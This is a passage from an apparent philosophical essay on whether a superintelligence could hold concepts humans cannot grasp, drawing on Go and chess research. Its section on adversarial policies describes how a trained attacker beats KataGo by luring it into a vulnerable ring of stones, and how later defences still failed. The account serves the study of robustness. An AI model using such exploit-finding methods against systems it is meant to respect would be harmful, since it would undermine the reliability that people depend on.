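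Vlerick's main objection is to step 3. A mind that lacks one way of representing a thing may still be able to represent it in another way. Suppose one creature locates a point with two coordinates. Another divides space into frames, and each frame into smaller frames, and narrows down to the point. Even if the second creature could never learn to use coordinates, it could locate every point as precisely as the first.

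This is a good reply to Fodor, but Vlerick concedes a lot to premise 3 by accepting that alien scientists might represent the world in ways we could never understand. If a superintelligence did the same, some of its concepts would be beyond us even if none of the facts were. How much this mattered would depend on how long the translations into our concepts were. Both creatures can locate a point quickly, but if our version of a machine's one-line plan ran to a million pages, having access to the same facts would not help us anticipate anything.

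Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) note in *The end of science?* that Fodor meant his argument to cover every cognitive system, and that he dismissed the idea of a mind without limits on what it can think as "just incoherent". A superintelligence would have a structure too, so there would be things it could not think, and some of them might be easy for people. The argument therefore supports the claim that different minds have different limits, but not the claim that a superintelligence could think everything we can.

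McGinn, unlike Fodor, gives a specific example. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness, and that humans cannot form a concept of this property. We can learn about our experiences through introspection, but not how they depend on the brain. We observe the brain through our senses, which present things in space, and McGinn argues that no spatial property would make the link between the brain and consciousness intelligible. He doesn't think we could infer the missing property from what we observe, either. We can get the idea of a molecule by imagining a much smaller version of the objects we see, but in his view, extending our observations in this way leads only to more physical properties, which leave the link just as puzzling.

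*Too hard for our kind of mind*, Fodor's review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, sums up the diagnosis. Either we are not smart enough to solve the problem, or "we're smart in the wrong way", which Fodor thinks may be the same thing. The difference is important for a superintelligence. McGinn says that a large increase in general intelligence would not help, and that our descendants will still be stumped, however big their frontal lobes grow, if they form their concepts of the world through perception and introspection. A machine that got its concepts from cameras and human writing might be stumped for the same reason.

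McGinn distinguishes relative closure, where some minds can solve a problem that others can't, from absolute closure, where no possible mind can. For example, elementary arithmetic is closed to armadillos but not to people. He leaves open which kind applies to consciousness. Premise 3 requires relative closure, because a machine would have no advantage over us on a problem that no mind could solve.

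The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that perception limits our ideas of matter so tightly that we could never have a true science of it. McGinn mentions this view and concedes that it now looks wrong. Like McGinn, Locke used a theory of how people form concepts to explain why a hard problem would stay unsolved, so his case should make people cautious about declaring a subject beyond human understanding.

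Thomas Nagel, whose work McGinn draws on, is best known for arguing that we can't conceive of what echolocation is like for a bat. Lacking that concept has little to do with plans or inventions, because engineers built sonar without knowing what a bat experiences. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel argues more generally that what exists does not depend on what we can think, so the world may have properties we can never grasp. Like McGinn's comparison with the monkey, this argument shows that closure is possible but not which things we can't grasp. Nagel was more hopeful than McGinn about consciousness. According to McGinn, he speculated that people might develop an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that are easier to relate to the physical world.

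The comparison with animals is the best evidence that some concepts are beyond human grasp. Every other species we know of has limits on what it can learn, however well it is taught, and it would be remarkable if humans had none. But no other species has writing or mathematics, and the replies to McGinn and Fodor rely on that difference.

### Davidson's doubt about alien concepts

In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson questioned whether we can make sense of a wholly alien set of concepts. He asked what could count as evidence that somebody had one. Suppose a visitor from another planet makes noises. To treat them as speech, we have to match some of them with beliefs about things around us, such as the belief that it is raining. We can do this only if we assume that the visitor is right about most things, by our own standards. If we could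 not translate any of the noises, Davidson argued, we would have no good reason to think they were a language.

A superintelligence would not have to be as alien as that for premise 3 to be true. The visitor might ask for bread and complain about the rain in words we can translate, but also use a word, say "glim", that we never work out. If the visitor could forecast earthquakes only by talking about glim, we would have good reason to think the word meant something. Researchers can run a similar test on a neural network by erasing a feature of the data that people can't perceive. If the network then does worse, it was using that feature.

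Davidson considered partial failures of translation and concluded that we can't clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. If the visitor says that whales are fish, it may be wrong about whales, or it may use "fish" for anything with fins that lives in the sea. This is a good reason not to talk as if concepts were objects we could count, but it doesn't help anyone understand glim.

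Nagel answered Davidson by imagining people who never develop past a mental age of nine. We could translate what they said, but they would never understand general relativity. If one of them suggested that the world had features none of them could conceive of, the suggestion would make sense and be true. Nagel saw no reason it should stop making sense when we say it about ourselves. I think he is right, but his argument doesn't settle whether there actually is a being that understands things we never could.

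### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that no concept is beyond human grasp. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he describes people as universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. The analogy is with a universal computer, which can run any program, so a better computer can only run programs faster or hold bigger ones. If human thought is universal in a similar way, a superintelligence could think much faster than us and remember much more, but it could not have a kind of understanding that we are incapable of.

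In *It's Mind Blowing That Our Minds Can't Be Blown*, the investor Naval (2021) gives a popular version of the view that our minds can absorb any idea "given the time and the effort". Brett, who is talking with him, compares belief in incomprehensible aliens to belief in a God beyond understanding, and calls both an appeal to the supernatural. But a claim about a machine's concepts isn't much like a claim about God, because we could check whether the machine's inventions worked and whether anyone could learn to make more of them. Naval adds that the aliens would presumably live under the same laws of physics as we do. Dogs also live under those laws and don't understand physics, so sharing them isn't enough for understanding.

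In an online forum, one participant claimed that a motivated person with enough time can grasp anything, because pen and paper make up for a small working memory (how much we can hold in mind at once). Another raised a more serious difficulty by asking whether this was true of someone with an IQ of 70, then of 80, then of 90. If the ability to grasp anything is all or nothing, it must begin at some IQ, and it is hard to see why someone ten points lower should lack it. If it comes in degrees, some possible mind may have more of it than the cleverest human.

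Some people with severe intellectual disabilities cannot learn algebra at any speed, so a defender of Deutsch can't just say that everybody is universal and that some people are slower. The defender could say instead that these people lack some component that other people have, as a computer with a broken part can't run every program. That is reasonable, but the defender would then have to explain how we know that the rest of us have every component.

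Others in the forum took the opposite view. One suggested that a chimpanzee's brain may be about as universal as ours, and that chimpanzees can't do mathematics because they have short lives, small working memories and no co-operative culture. Another strongly disagreed and doubted that anyone could teach a typical chimpanzee mathematics. Even if the first view is true, it adds little to the case against premise 3. If limits of time and memory are enough to keep every chimpanzee from learning algebra, similar limits might keep every human from grasping some other concept.

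A system can also be universal for one purpose but not for another. Ordinary whole-number notation can express any whole number, however large, but it can't express a half. Someone who had only ever counted sheep might think the notation could express every number.

Time alone severely limits what a person can work through. A clerk who carried out a computer program by hand, doing one step a second and never sleeping, would need nearly 32 years to reproduce one second of work by a computer that does a billion steps a second. She would need nearly 32 million years if the computer did a quadrillion. Deutsch answers that people can add to their speed and memory with technology. That may be true, but then the claim is about people with their tools, and perhaps with altered brains, and we can no longer infer from it what the people who first meet a superintelligence will be able to understand.

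### Paper, instruments and other people

Boudry and colleagues think that pessimists are wrong to consider only a single unaided brain. Our eyes can't detect X-rays, but film can. Scientists can't model the climate in their heads, but they can with mathematics and a computer. Vlerick compares the unaided brain to a crane operator, whose own strength is no guide to how much the crane can lift. McGinn remarks that humans can't fly, and Vlerick answers that we fly in aeroplanes.

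Even writing something down can make it easier to understand. Most people lose track of the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" only because they have to hold too many unfinished phrases in mind at once. It is easy to follow when written out in pieces: the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped.

McGinn could object that his problem needs a new kind of concept, which extra memory won't supply. Vlerick replies that tools change how people reason as well as how much they can handle. According to Vlerick, Kant argued that the human mind could only conceive of space and time as absolute. Perhaps that is true of an unaided mind, but Einstein used mathematics and the work of earlier scientists to replace that picture.

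Other people are also a kind of tool. Boudry and colleagues say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but that the scientific community does. They expect any limit on human knowledge to appear gradually, with each advance taking more effort and yielding less, rather than as a sudden stop. They also argue that anyone who calls a mystery permanent should have to show that no possible combination of tools would bring us closer to solving it.

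Nobody can list the tools of the future, so nobody can show that a concept will stay beyond humans whatever combination of tools they use, or that some combination will always be enough. Boudry and colleagues stress that the supply of combinations is open-ended, but an endless series can still leave things out, as the series of even numbers leaves out seven. Vlerick himself accepts that parts of the world may turn out to be beyond us, and denies only that this follows from the limits of our biology.

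The answer also depends on which tools count. If a person may consult a superintelligence, then a person with tools can do whatever the superintelligence can, and premise 3 is false for an uninteresting reason. Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), gives an example of a tool that performs a task without teaching its user the skill. People learned to fly helicopters, but they couldn't control quadcopters, which have four rotors, until digital flight controllers could handle most of the control. A pilot can now fly a quadcopter without learning to balance its rotors herself.

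Wolfram, a computer scientist, also gives a reason to doubt that a group of people can always do what a larger mind could. Some discoveries are analogies between distant fields, such as applying an idea from relativity to evolution, and somebody has to know enough about both fields to make them. Fewer people can do so as knowledge grows, and he thinks a bigger brain or an AI could do something here that is fundamentally beyond us. "Beyond us" may be too strong, because once somebody has found an analogy, specialists from the two fields can usually work through it together. But somebody has to find the analogy first, and a chemist and an economist who each know half of it may never discuss it with each other.

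### Following the steps and understanding the idea

Boudry and colleagues distinguish having an accurate representation of something from having an intuitive grasp of it. Their example is a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can work out how many corners and edges it has and what its projection into three dimensions looks like, but they probably can't picture it as they can a cube.

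Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, use the distinction to argue against McGinn. His evidence that we are closed to the explanation of consciousness is largely that the subject bewilders us. But quantum mechanics bewilders physicists too, and they still use its equations to describe the behaviour of particles accurately. Conversely, someone can perfectly understand Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, and still be wrong about the solar system. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for scientific knowledge.

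They are right about the feeling, but a person can also lack the more useful ability to work out what will happen in a new situation. A driver who follows a satnav through a strange city understands every instruction and reaches her destination, but if a road is closed and the satnav fails, she is lost. A taxi driver who knows the city can find another way and predict which streets will fill up when a bridge shuts. Physicists know quantum mechanics more as the taxi driver knows the city, because even if they find it strange, they can work out what will happen in a new experiment.

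Anticipating a superintelligence depends on this practical kind of understanding. A machine might give us a plan in which every step is easy to check, and we might still be unable to explain why the plan as a whole works or to produce another like it. Even after we had checked that plan, the machine's next one could surprise us just as much.

However, people can fail to understand something without lacking a concept. Chess programmers have built databases that list perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. Some wins take fifty moves or more, and strong players can't find a reason for many of the moves. The database contains no concept that the players lack, and there may be no reason for those moves beyond the fact that a computer checked every alternative.

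### What a bigger brain might hold

In his essay, Wolfram asks what would change if a brain had many more neurons than the roughly 100 billion in a human brain. Some questions have shortcuts. For example, you can work out what day of the week a date in the next century will fall on without counting the days in between. But for many systems, he argues, no general shortcut exists, and the only way to learn what will happen is to go through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility. Every such system still has some regularities that allow a shortcut, which he calls pockets of reducibility, and he thinks our concepts pick these out. There are infinitely many of these pockets, so no finite mind will ever have concepts for all of them.

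On this view a bigger brain would have room for more shortcuts. Wolfram says that a human language has about 30,000 common words, while artificial neural networks can already contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which have no name. He adds that some may be "incidental examples of compression" that are useful at only one place in the network. A bigger brain could probably also hold more in working memory than the five to seven items he gives for adults, so it could follow more deeply nested phrases and build more layers of abstraction.

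He is less sure that any of this would amount to a different kind of thought. Most of the higher abstractions he has learned do not feel different in structure once he understands them. Users of his programming language, the Wolfram Language, often take months or years to get used to one level of abstraction before they can move to the next. But ideas that seemed obscure when he began developing the language are now more familiar, and he says it "just takes education" to learn them. He suspects that going further takes both education and brain capacity, but he can't say how much of each.

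Wolfram suspects that no system that works like a brain, whatever its size, could grasp combinators directly, though it could use a computer to run them. Combinators are a notation, more than a century old, that can express any computation with a few very abstract operations. Most people find them almost impossible to understand. If Wolfram is right, a superintelligence that works like a brain would be no better able than we are to grasp them directly.

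The essay is speculative, and Wolfram presents it as an exploration. It relies on his own theory of computation, comparisons with animals and neural networks, and his experience designing a language. For most of the essay, he also assumes that the bigger brain has the same basic design as ours. A superintelligence might be designed differently, and he says a mind that could follow several trains of thought at once would need a different design, not just more neurons.

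Wolfram gives two pictures of what talking to such a mind would be like. In one, we are like a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and catches only an occasional "sit" or "fetch", learning nothing about philosophy. In the other, the mind gives us a rough version of what it means, as an adult might for a five-year-old. A child who hears that germs are tiny living things that can make her ill doesn't know any biology, but she can work out that she should wash her hands and keep away from a friend with a cold. If a superintelligence's concepts have useful simple versions, premise 3 could be true and people could still foresee some of what those concepts make possible.

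## What human experts have learned from superhuman systems

Board games are a good place to look for concepts that machines have and people lack, because programs have outplayed every human at chess and Go for years and anyone can test an odd idea by playing it out. The most famous candidate for such a concept comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

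### Move 37

On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players often used shoulder hits, but usually on the fourth line, against a stone on the third. A shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent build along the fourth, and players had long believed that this gave away too much territory at the side. One commentator thought at first that the move was a mistake. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games and could estimate how likely a person was to choose any given move. Wired reported that AlphaGo's estimate for this one was about one in ten thousand.

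Players later explained the move in familiar terms. The stone gave up territory at the side for influence over the centre, where it worked together with Black's other stones. Go students learn early about trading territory for influence, so this explanation needs no new concept, only a different view of what the trade is worth. In terms of the four grades of access, the move was expressible and had a small prior, but it was hardly salient, so few strong players would have spent any time on it.

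Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that humans had not thought of, and they say that nobody yet understands the concept behind the move. The players' explanation doesn't refute this, because a single move is easy to explain once you know that it worked. A harder test is whether the explanation helps a player find another move of the same kind in a position they haven't seen. Researchers have run a test like that in chess.

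### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched inside it for concepts that the best human players didn't have. They call the machine's knowledge M and human knowledge H, and M−H is the knowledge only the machine has. They count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as part of M−H, so a concept can qualify even if it is built entirely from things humans already know.

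AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates who is winning in a position and which moves look promising. The search uses these estimates to explore many possible continuations and choose one. As the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiply each activation by its weight and add the results, and the sum measures how strongly the concept is present in that position.

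To find such weights without deciding in advance what to look for, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines that it rejected. Suppose AlphaZero gives up a pawn to free a bishop. Whatever activations track the bishop's freedom should be higher along the chosen line than along one that keeps the pawn. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for weights $v$ that satisfy

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

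Here $z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations $t$ moves into the chosen line, $z_t^{-}$ for those at the same point in a rejected line, and $T$ for the length of the line. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Of all the lists that satisfy the inequality, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. A list of all zeros would satisfy it trivially, so that list has to be excluded. The researchers also added rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, so that a chance difference was less likely to be mistaken for a concept.

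"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" used only chess positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the other. They differed in something AlphaZero had learned late in its training, which was therefore unlikely to be as basic as the value of a rook.

### The two filters

This search produces many lists of weights, but plenty of them are useless because they correspond to ideas that every club player knows or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove these.

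The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. For each concept, the researchers collected "prototypes", positions where the chosen line satisfied the concept's inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the full version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the test positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For the concepts shown in the published graphs, fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would otherwise have needed between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

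The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers ran thousands of positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted a set of basic activation patterns from each group. They then tried to rebuild each concept's weights by mixing patterns from one set or the other. A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match no matter how many patterns the researchers used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every thousand candidates, 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

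A concept counts as "novel" here if it is easier to build from AlphaZero's games than from human games. That is a reasonable measure, but it can't show that no person has ever had the idea, because game records contain only what grandmasters played. A grandmaster may know about a plan but avoid it because it is too risky to carry out with ten minutes on the clock. Schut and colleagues point out that people play to beat a particular opponent, who may be tired or short of time, while AlphaZero trained to play the best move.

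The researchers chose which layers to search by comparing the rank of the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on human games. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If a network described each position with two numbers, and the second was always double the first, the rank would be one, because the second number would add no information. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5 per cent. At the layer used to propose moves, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human games. Before the network processed them, the boards were very slightly more varied in the human games (730 against 728), so the higher ranks for AlphaZero's games don't simply come from more varied positions.

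This is decent evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, but not that M contains H. As with the rules about the lamp, the larger set need not contain the smaller one. Measuring the rank of both sets of games together would help, because it would stay at 8,269 if all the human directions lay within AlphaZero's. The published table doesn't include this combined rank.

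Even that measurement would only compare the games as AlphaZero's network represents them. If grandmasters use a concept that the network has no activations for, it can't add to the human rank, which makes it hard to judge whether grandmasters or AlphaZero use more concepts.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to people. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in classical chess, blitz or the women's championship. In the first phase, each player tried to solve puzzles that exemplified three or four concepts. In the second, the players saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

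| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the last figure as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16. With either figure, the fourth player improved by one puzzle.

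Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. The first player went from zero correct answers to five, which was nearly half of the improvement. If that player had learned nothing and the two sets were equally hard, the chance of all five correct answers coming after the teaching would be about 1 in 54. This suggests that the player learned something, but a player who scores zero is also quite likely to have been unlucky, and would probably do better the next time without any teaching.

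In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The detour, which looks like a waste of time, drew Black's pawn to h6 and left the king less safe. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. By the usual count, White trades nine points for six, and gets only better long-term chances rather than an immediate attack. The same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn were still on its original square.

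Every strong player knows about provoking a weakness and has seen a queen sacrifice, but combining them for such a slow reward was new, and the grandmaster missed it. Players made similar comments about the various puzzles. They called moves "something new" and "not natural", and one player described an idea as "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution.

Schut and colleagues suspect that people build up habits about which concepts matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero has formed different ones. For example, it puts less weight on the value of the pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If that is the whole difference, the grandmasters' problem was mostly that they didn't think of the ideas in time, even though they could state and follow them.

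### Whether the players learned the concepts

The experiment had no control group, so it could not rule out practice effects. That would have required some grandmasters to study AlphaZero puzzles unrelated to the concepts before trying the final set. A player might have improved just by learning that the answer was usually a quiet move that looked wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players at this level look for strange moves anyway and are harder to prime than weaker players.

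Differences in puzzle difficulty are a smaller problem. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random, so neither set should have been systematically easier. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could well have been easier by chance.

The experiment on student networks did include the right control. Some networks trained on a concept's prototypes and others on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The networks trained on prototypes learned the concept faster, but they also did better on random positions. So the prototypes were good general training material, at least for a network, and the grandmasters may have benefited in the same way.

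The reported standard error is also too small. Across the 13 concepts, players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles after the teaching, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would make a true average near zero very unlikely. But they report that scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each concept counts once, the standard error for results this mixed can't be below about 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain would still pass the usual test of significance, but much more narrowly.

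The study still has value as a proof of concept, which is all the paper claims it to be. One clear success is enough to show that people can learn some of the knowledge found only in the machine. The player who went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on the concept behind the bishop puzzle may be such a case. A second study with a control group and more puzzles could probably settle the question.

A larger study with the same design could not show that all of AlphaZero's concepts are learnable, because the first filter discarded whatever the student network didn't pick up. Many of the discarded candidates were probably noise, but some may have been real concepts that were too hard to teach by example, and no grandmaster saw them. Schut and colleagues also looked only for concepts that correspond to a simple weighted sum, and AlphaZero may have others that don't.

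The result counts against premise 3 but does not refute it. It suggests that the best humans can learn at least some concepts that humans had not already developed, given a few examples and some hours of study. It does not show whether they could learn concepts that require more than that.

### Human concepts inside chess programs

There is better evidence about the overlap between M and H. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), co-written by former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, examined how much human chess knowledge the program had rediscovered for itself. The study used probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a human concept, such as king safety, from the network's activations. If a probe succeeds on positions that weren't used to fit it, the network contains the information in some easily readable form.

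McGrath and colleagues found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although the network started with none of these concepts. According to the news site The Decoder, AlphaZero first learned how much the pieces were worth. It then acquired basic opening knowledge in a short stretch of training and spent the rest of the time refining it.

This supports premise 2 more strongly than Schut's rank comparison does. AlphaZero arrived at a good part of what humans know without learning from any human games. But the researchers could only probe for concepts that somebody had already defined precisely enough to compute, and they reported finding many human concepts, not all of them. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the network, which may not use it.

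Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a less reassuring pattern in a different program. The program is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it plays at grandmaster level without any search. They probed four of its 18 layers for six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where enemy pawns can't chase a knight away). The probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate by layer 15, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

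Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. They may be right, but another possible explanation is more ordinary. The last layers have to turn everything into a choice of move, and once that choice is nearly made, the network no longer has to represent the centre in a form that a simple probe can read. Showing that new concepts had replaced the human ones would require finding the new ones, as Schut and colleagues tried to do.

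The same program also had trouble with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Its play fell to near amateur level. Human grandmasters also play Chess960 less well than ordinary chess, but their play doesn't fall that far. The researchers' most accurate type of probe, when fitted to ordinary chess, was 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on Chess960, depending on the concept. The program's grandmaster-level results in ordinary chess were therefore a poor guide to how much of a grandmaster's knowledge it had.

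### Go after AlphaGo

The chess experiment involved only four people over a few sessions. Go provides a much larger but less controlled test, because the whole profession has been studying with superhuman programs for years. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the study used a strong Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice.

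"Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty" found that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. The players also departed from all previously recorded games more often, and these new moves became more strongly associated with good play. Memorising the programs' openings could explain some of this, because a copied move is new the first time anyone plays it. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from copying and how much from understanding. The measure of move quality is also biased, since the program that graded the moves belongs to the same family as the ones the players trained with.

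Still, the chess results fit this pattern. Once experts could study the programs' ideas, they came to understand and use many of them, and their play improved by the programs' standard. They have not caught up, however, and they could have improved since 2015 without understanding everything the programs do.

### Where superhuman Go programs fail

Humans have also surprised superhuman systems. Lee Sedol won the fourth game of the 2016 match after playing a move that AlphaGo had rated as unlikely as its own move 37. Wired put the odds at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo responded badly and never recovered. This was one move by one of the best players in history, and people reasonably assumed that later programs would have no such weaknesses.

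Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it easily.

Its most effective trick relies on the rule that a connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's own stones join up in a ring, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late, and loses a huge number of stones at once. A decent amateur would see the danger many moves earlier.

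Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player and one of the researchers, learned the trick from the attacking program and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play, the Financial Times reported in February 2023.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The old attack became much less effective, but a newly trained attacker beat the improved version 91 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained the defender against a series of new attackers, and built a Go program around a different type of network. New attackers still won 81 per cent of games against the first and 78 per cent against the second. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring.

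This is the clearest case so far of a superhuman system that lacks something ordinary players have. What KataGo has learned about which groups are safe doesn't carry over properly to rings. Premise 2 is therefore false for KataGo, and the gap has been surprisingly hard to close by training it on more examples.

It is less clear how far this extends to a superintelligence that could search for its own weaknesses. Pelrine learned the ring strategy from a computer, which found it by playing enormous numbers of games against a copy of KataGo that couldn't adapt. People facing a superintelligence probably wouldn't have such a copy to practise on.

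### New words for machine concepts

Grandmasters have no word for the idea behind AlphaZero's bishop move. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for such ideas. They start from the premise that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts, and they treat understanding an AI system as a problem of communication. Chess players already use terms such as "fork", for an attack on two pieces at once, so they don't have to explain the idea every time. They argue that people who study AI systems need a similar vocabulary for what the systems are doing.

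A good new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. Hewitt and colleagues also want it to refer to something just beyond what people already understand. They borrow this condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. Schut's team chose world champions for the same reason. Like the teachability filter, this condition assumes that the concept is learnable, so the proposal offers little help with concepts that humans could never grasp.

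One objection to coining new words for machine concepts is that any such concept could be described in ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but say the description could be long and cumbersome. They compare it to talking about houses without the word "house", which you could do, but which would make it hard to get to "houseboat" or "courthouse". If they are right, new words mainly make concepts more salient and easier to combine, and the concepts could already be expressed without them.

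Another objection is that the gap will close by itself as models get larger and better at using human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems may have become more like us as they approached human ability, but will become less like us as they pass it, because "we do not yet know how to do what we can't". This does not follow, because a system can also pass us just by searching more deeply, as chess programs do, without using any concept that we would need a new word for.

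The same group has since tested the method on language models, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added invented words to Gemma, a small open model from Google, and trained only the numbers for those words. Each training example contained a question, a request that used the new word, and an answer of the kind the word was meant to name. For one word the answers were all a single sentence long, for another all flattering, and for a third all wrong.

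The words worked well. Gemma's answers normally ran to about 43 sentences, and the word for single-sentence answers cut them to about two. Across seven such concepts, the new words closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The exception was a word for long answers, which closed only 36 per cent.

The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant and tested each definition by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. On average, the definitions closed 83 per cent of the gap, compared with 39 per cent for the best single-word synonym for each concept. The model could therefore usually put into English what it had learned from the examples.

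Gemma's synonym for the invented word that produced single-sentence answers was "lack". No English speaker would take "give me a lack answer" as a request to be brief, but it cut Gemma's answers from 43 sentences to 16 on average. It also cut the median answer from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had not been exposed to the invented word. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym. The two models share a use of "lack" that people don't, but people understand the concept behind it, which is brevity.

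Most of these tests also ran in the easier direction, from a human concept to a word that a machine can use. The closest example to a machine concept was a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable. People have no everyday term for that quality. The new word conveyed it to the model, while a few examples in the prompt generally did not. But the learner was again a language model. A comparable test for people would give them the word and some examples, then check whether they could identify another answer that fits the word.

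## Whether self-improvement leads to concepts out of human reach

AlphaZero formed new chess concepts while its search and training procedure, both written by DeepMind's engineers, stayed the same. A system that improved itself would rewrite those parts too. According to Premise 1, this would lead it to concepts and heuristics that humans don't have.

The case for premise 1 starts with arithmetic about search. Suppose a program designs circuits by trying variations, and one variation in 500 is worth keeping. A design that needs two such finds in a row turns up once in 250,000 attempts, so a program with time for 10,000 attempts will probably miss it. If a heuristic throws out nine in ten of the worthless variations before the program tests them, about one in fifty of the rest is worth keeping, and two in a row turn up about once in 2,500 attempts. The same 10,000 attempts should now find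 the design about four times. The heuristic makes the program likely to find a design that it could already express.

A program that can find better heuristics can use them to improve its search repeatedly. New concepts help in a similar way. For example, a program that has stored the concept of multiplication can use it in one step instead of rebuilding it from addition every time. After many rounds, the program may be trying ideas that its first version would never have reached, but this doesn't show whether people could reach them too.

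### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built Eurisko, the best-known early program of this kind, from an earlier one called AM (Automated Mathematician). According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics. AM derived addition from combining sets, and multiplication from addition. A heuristic for studying the inverse of interesting operations led it to divisors, and another for looking at extreme cases led it to primes, the numbers with only two divisors. After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce rubbish, such as a number that is both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

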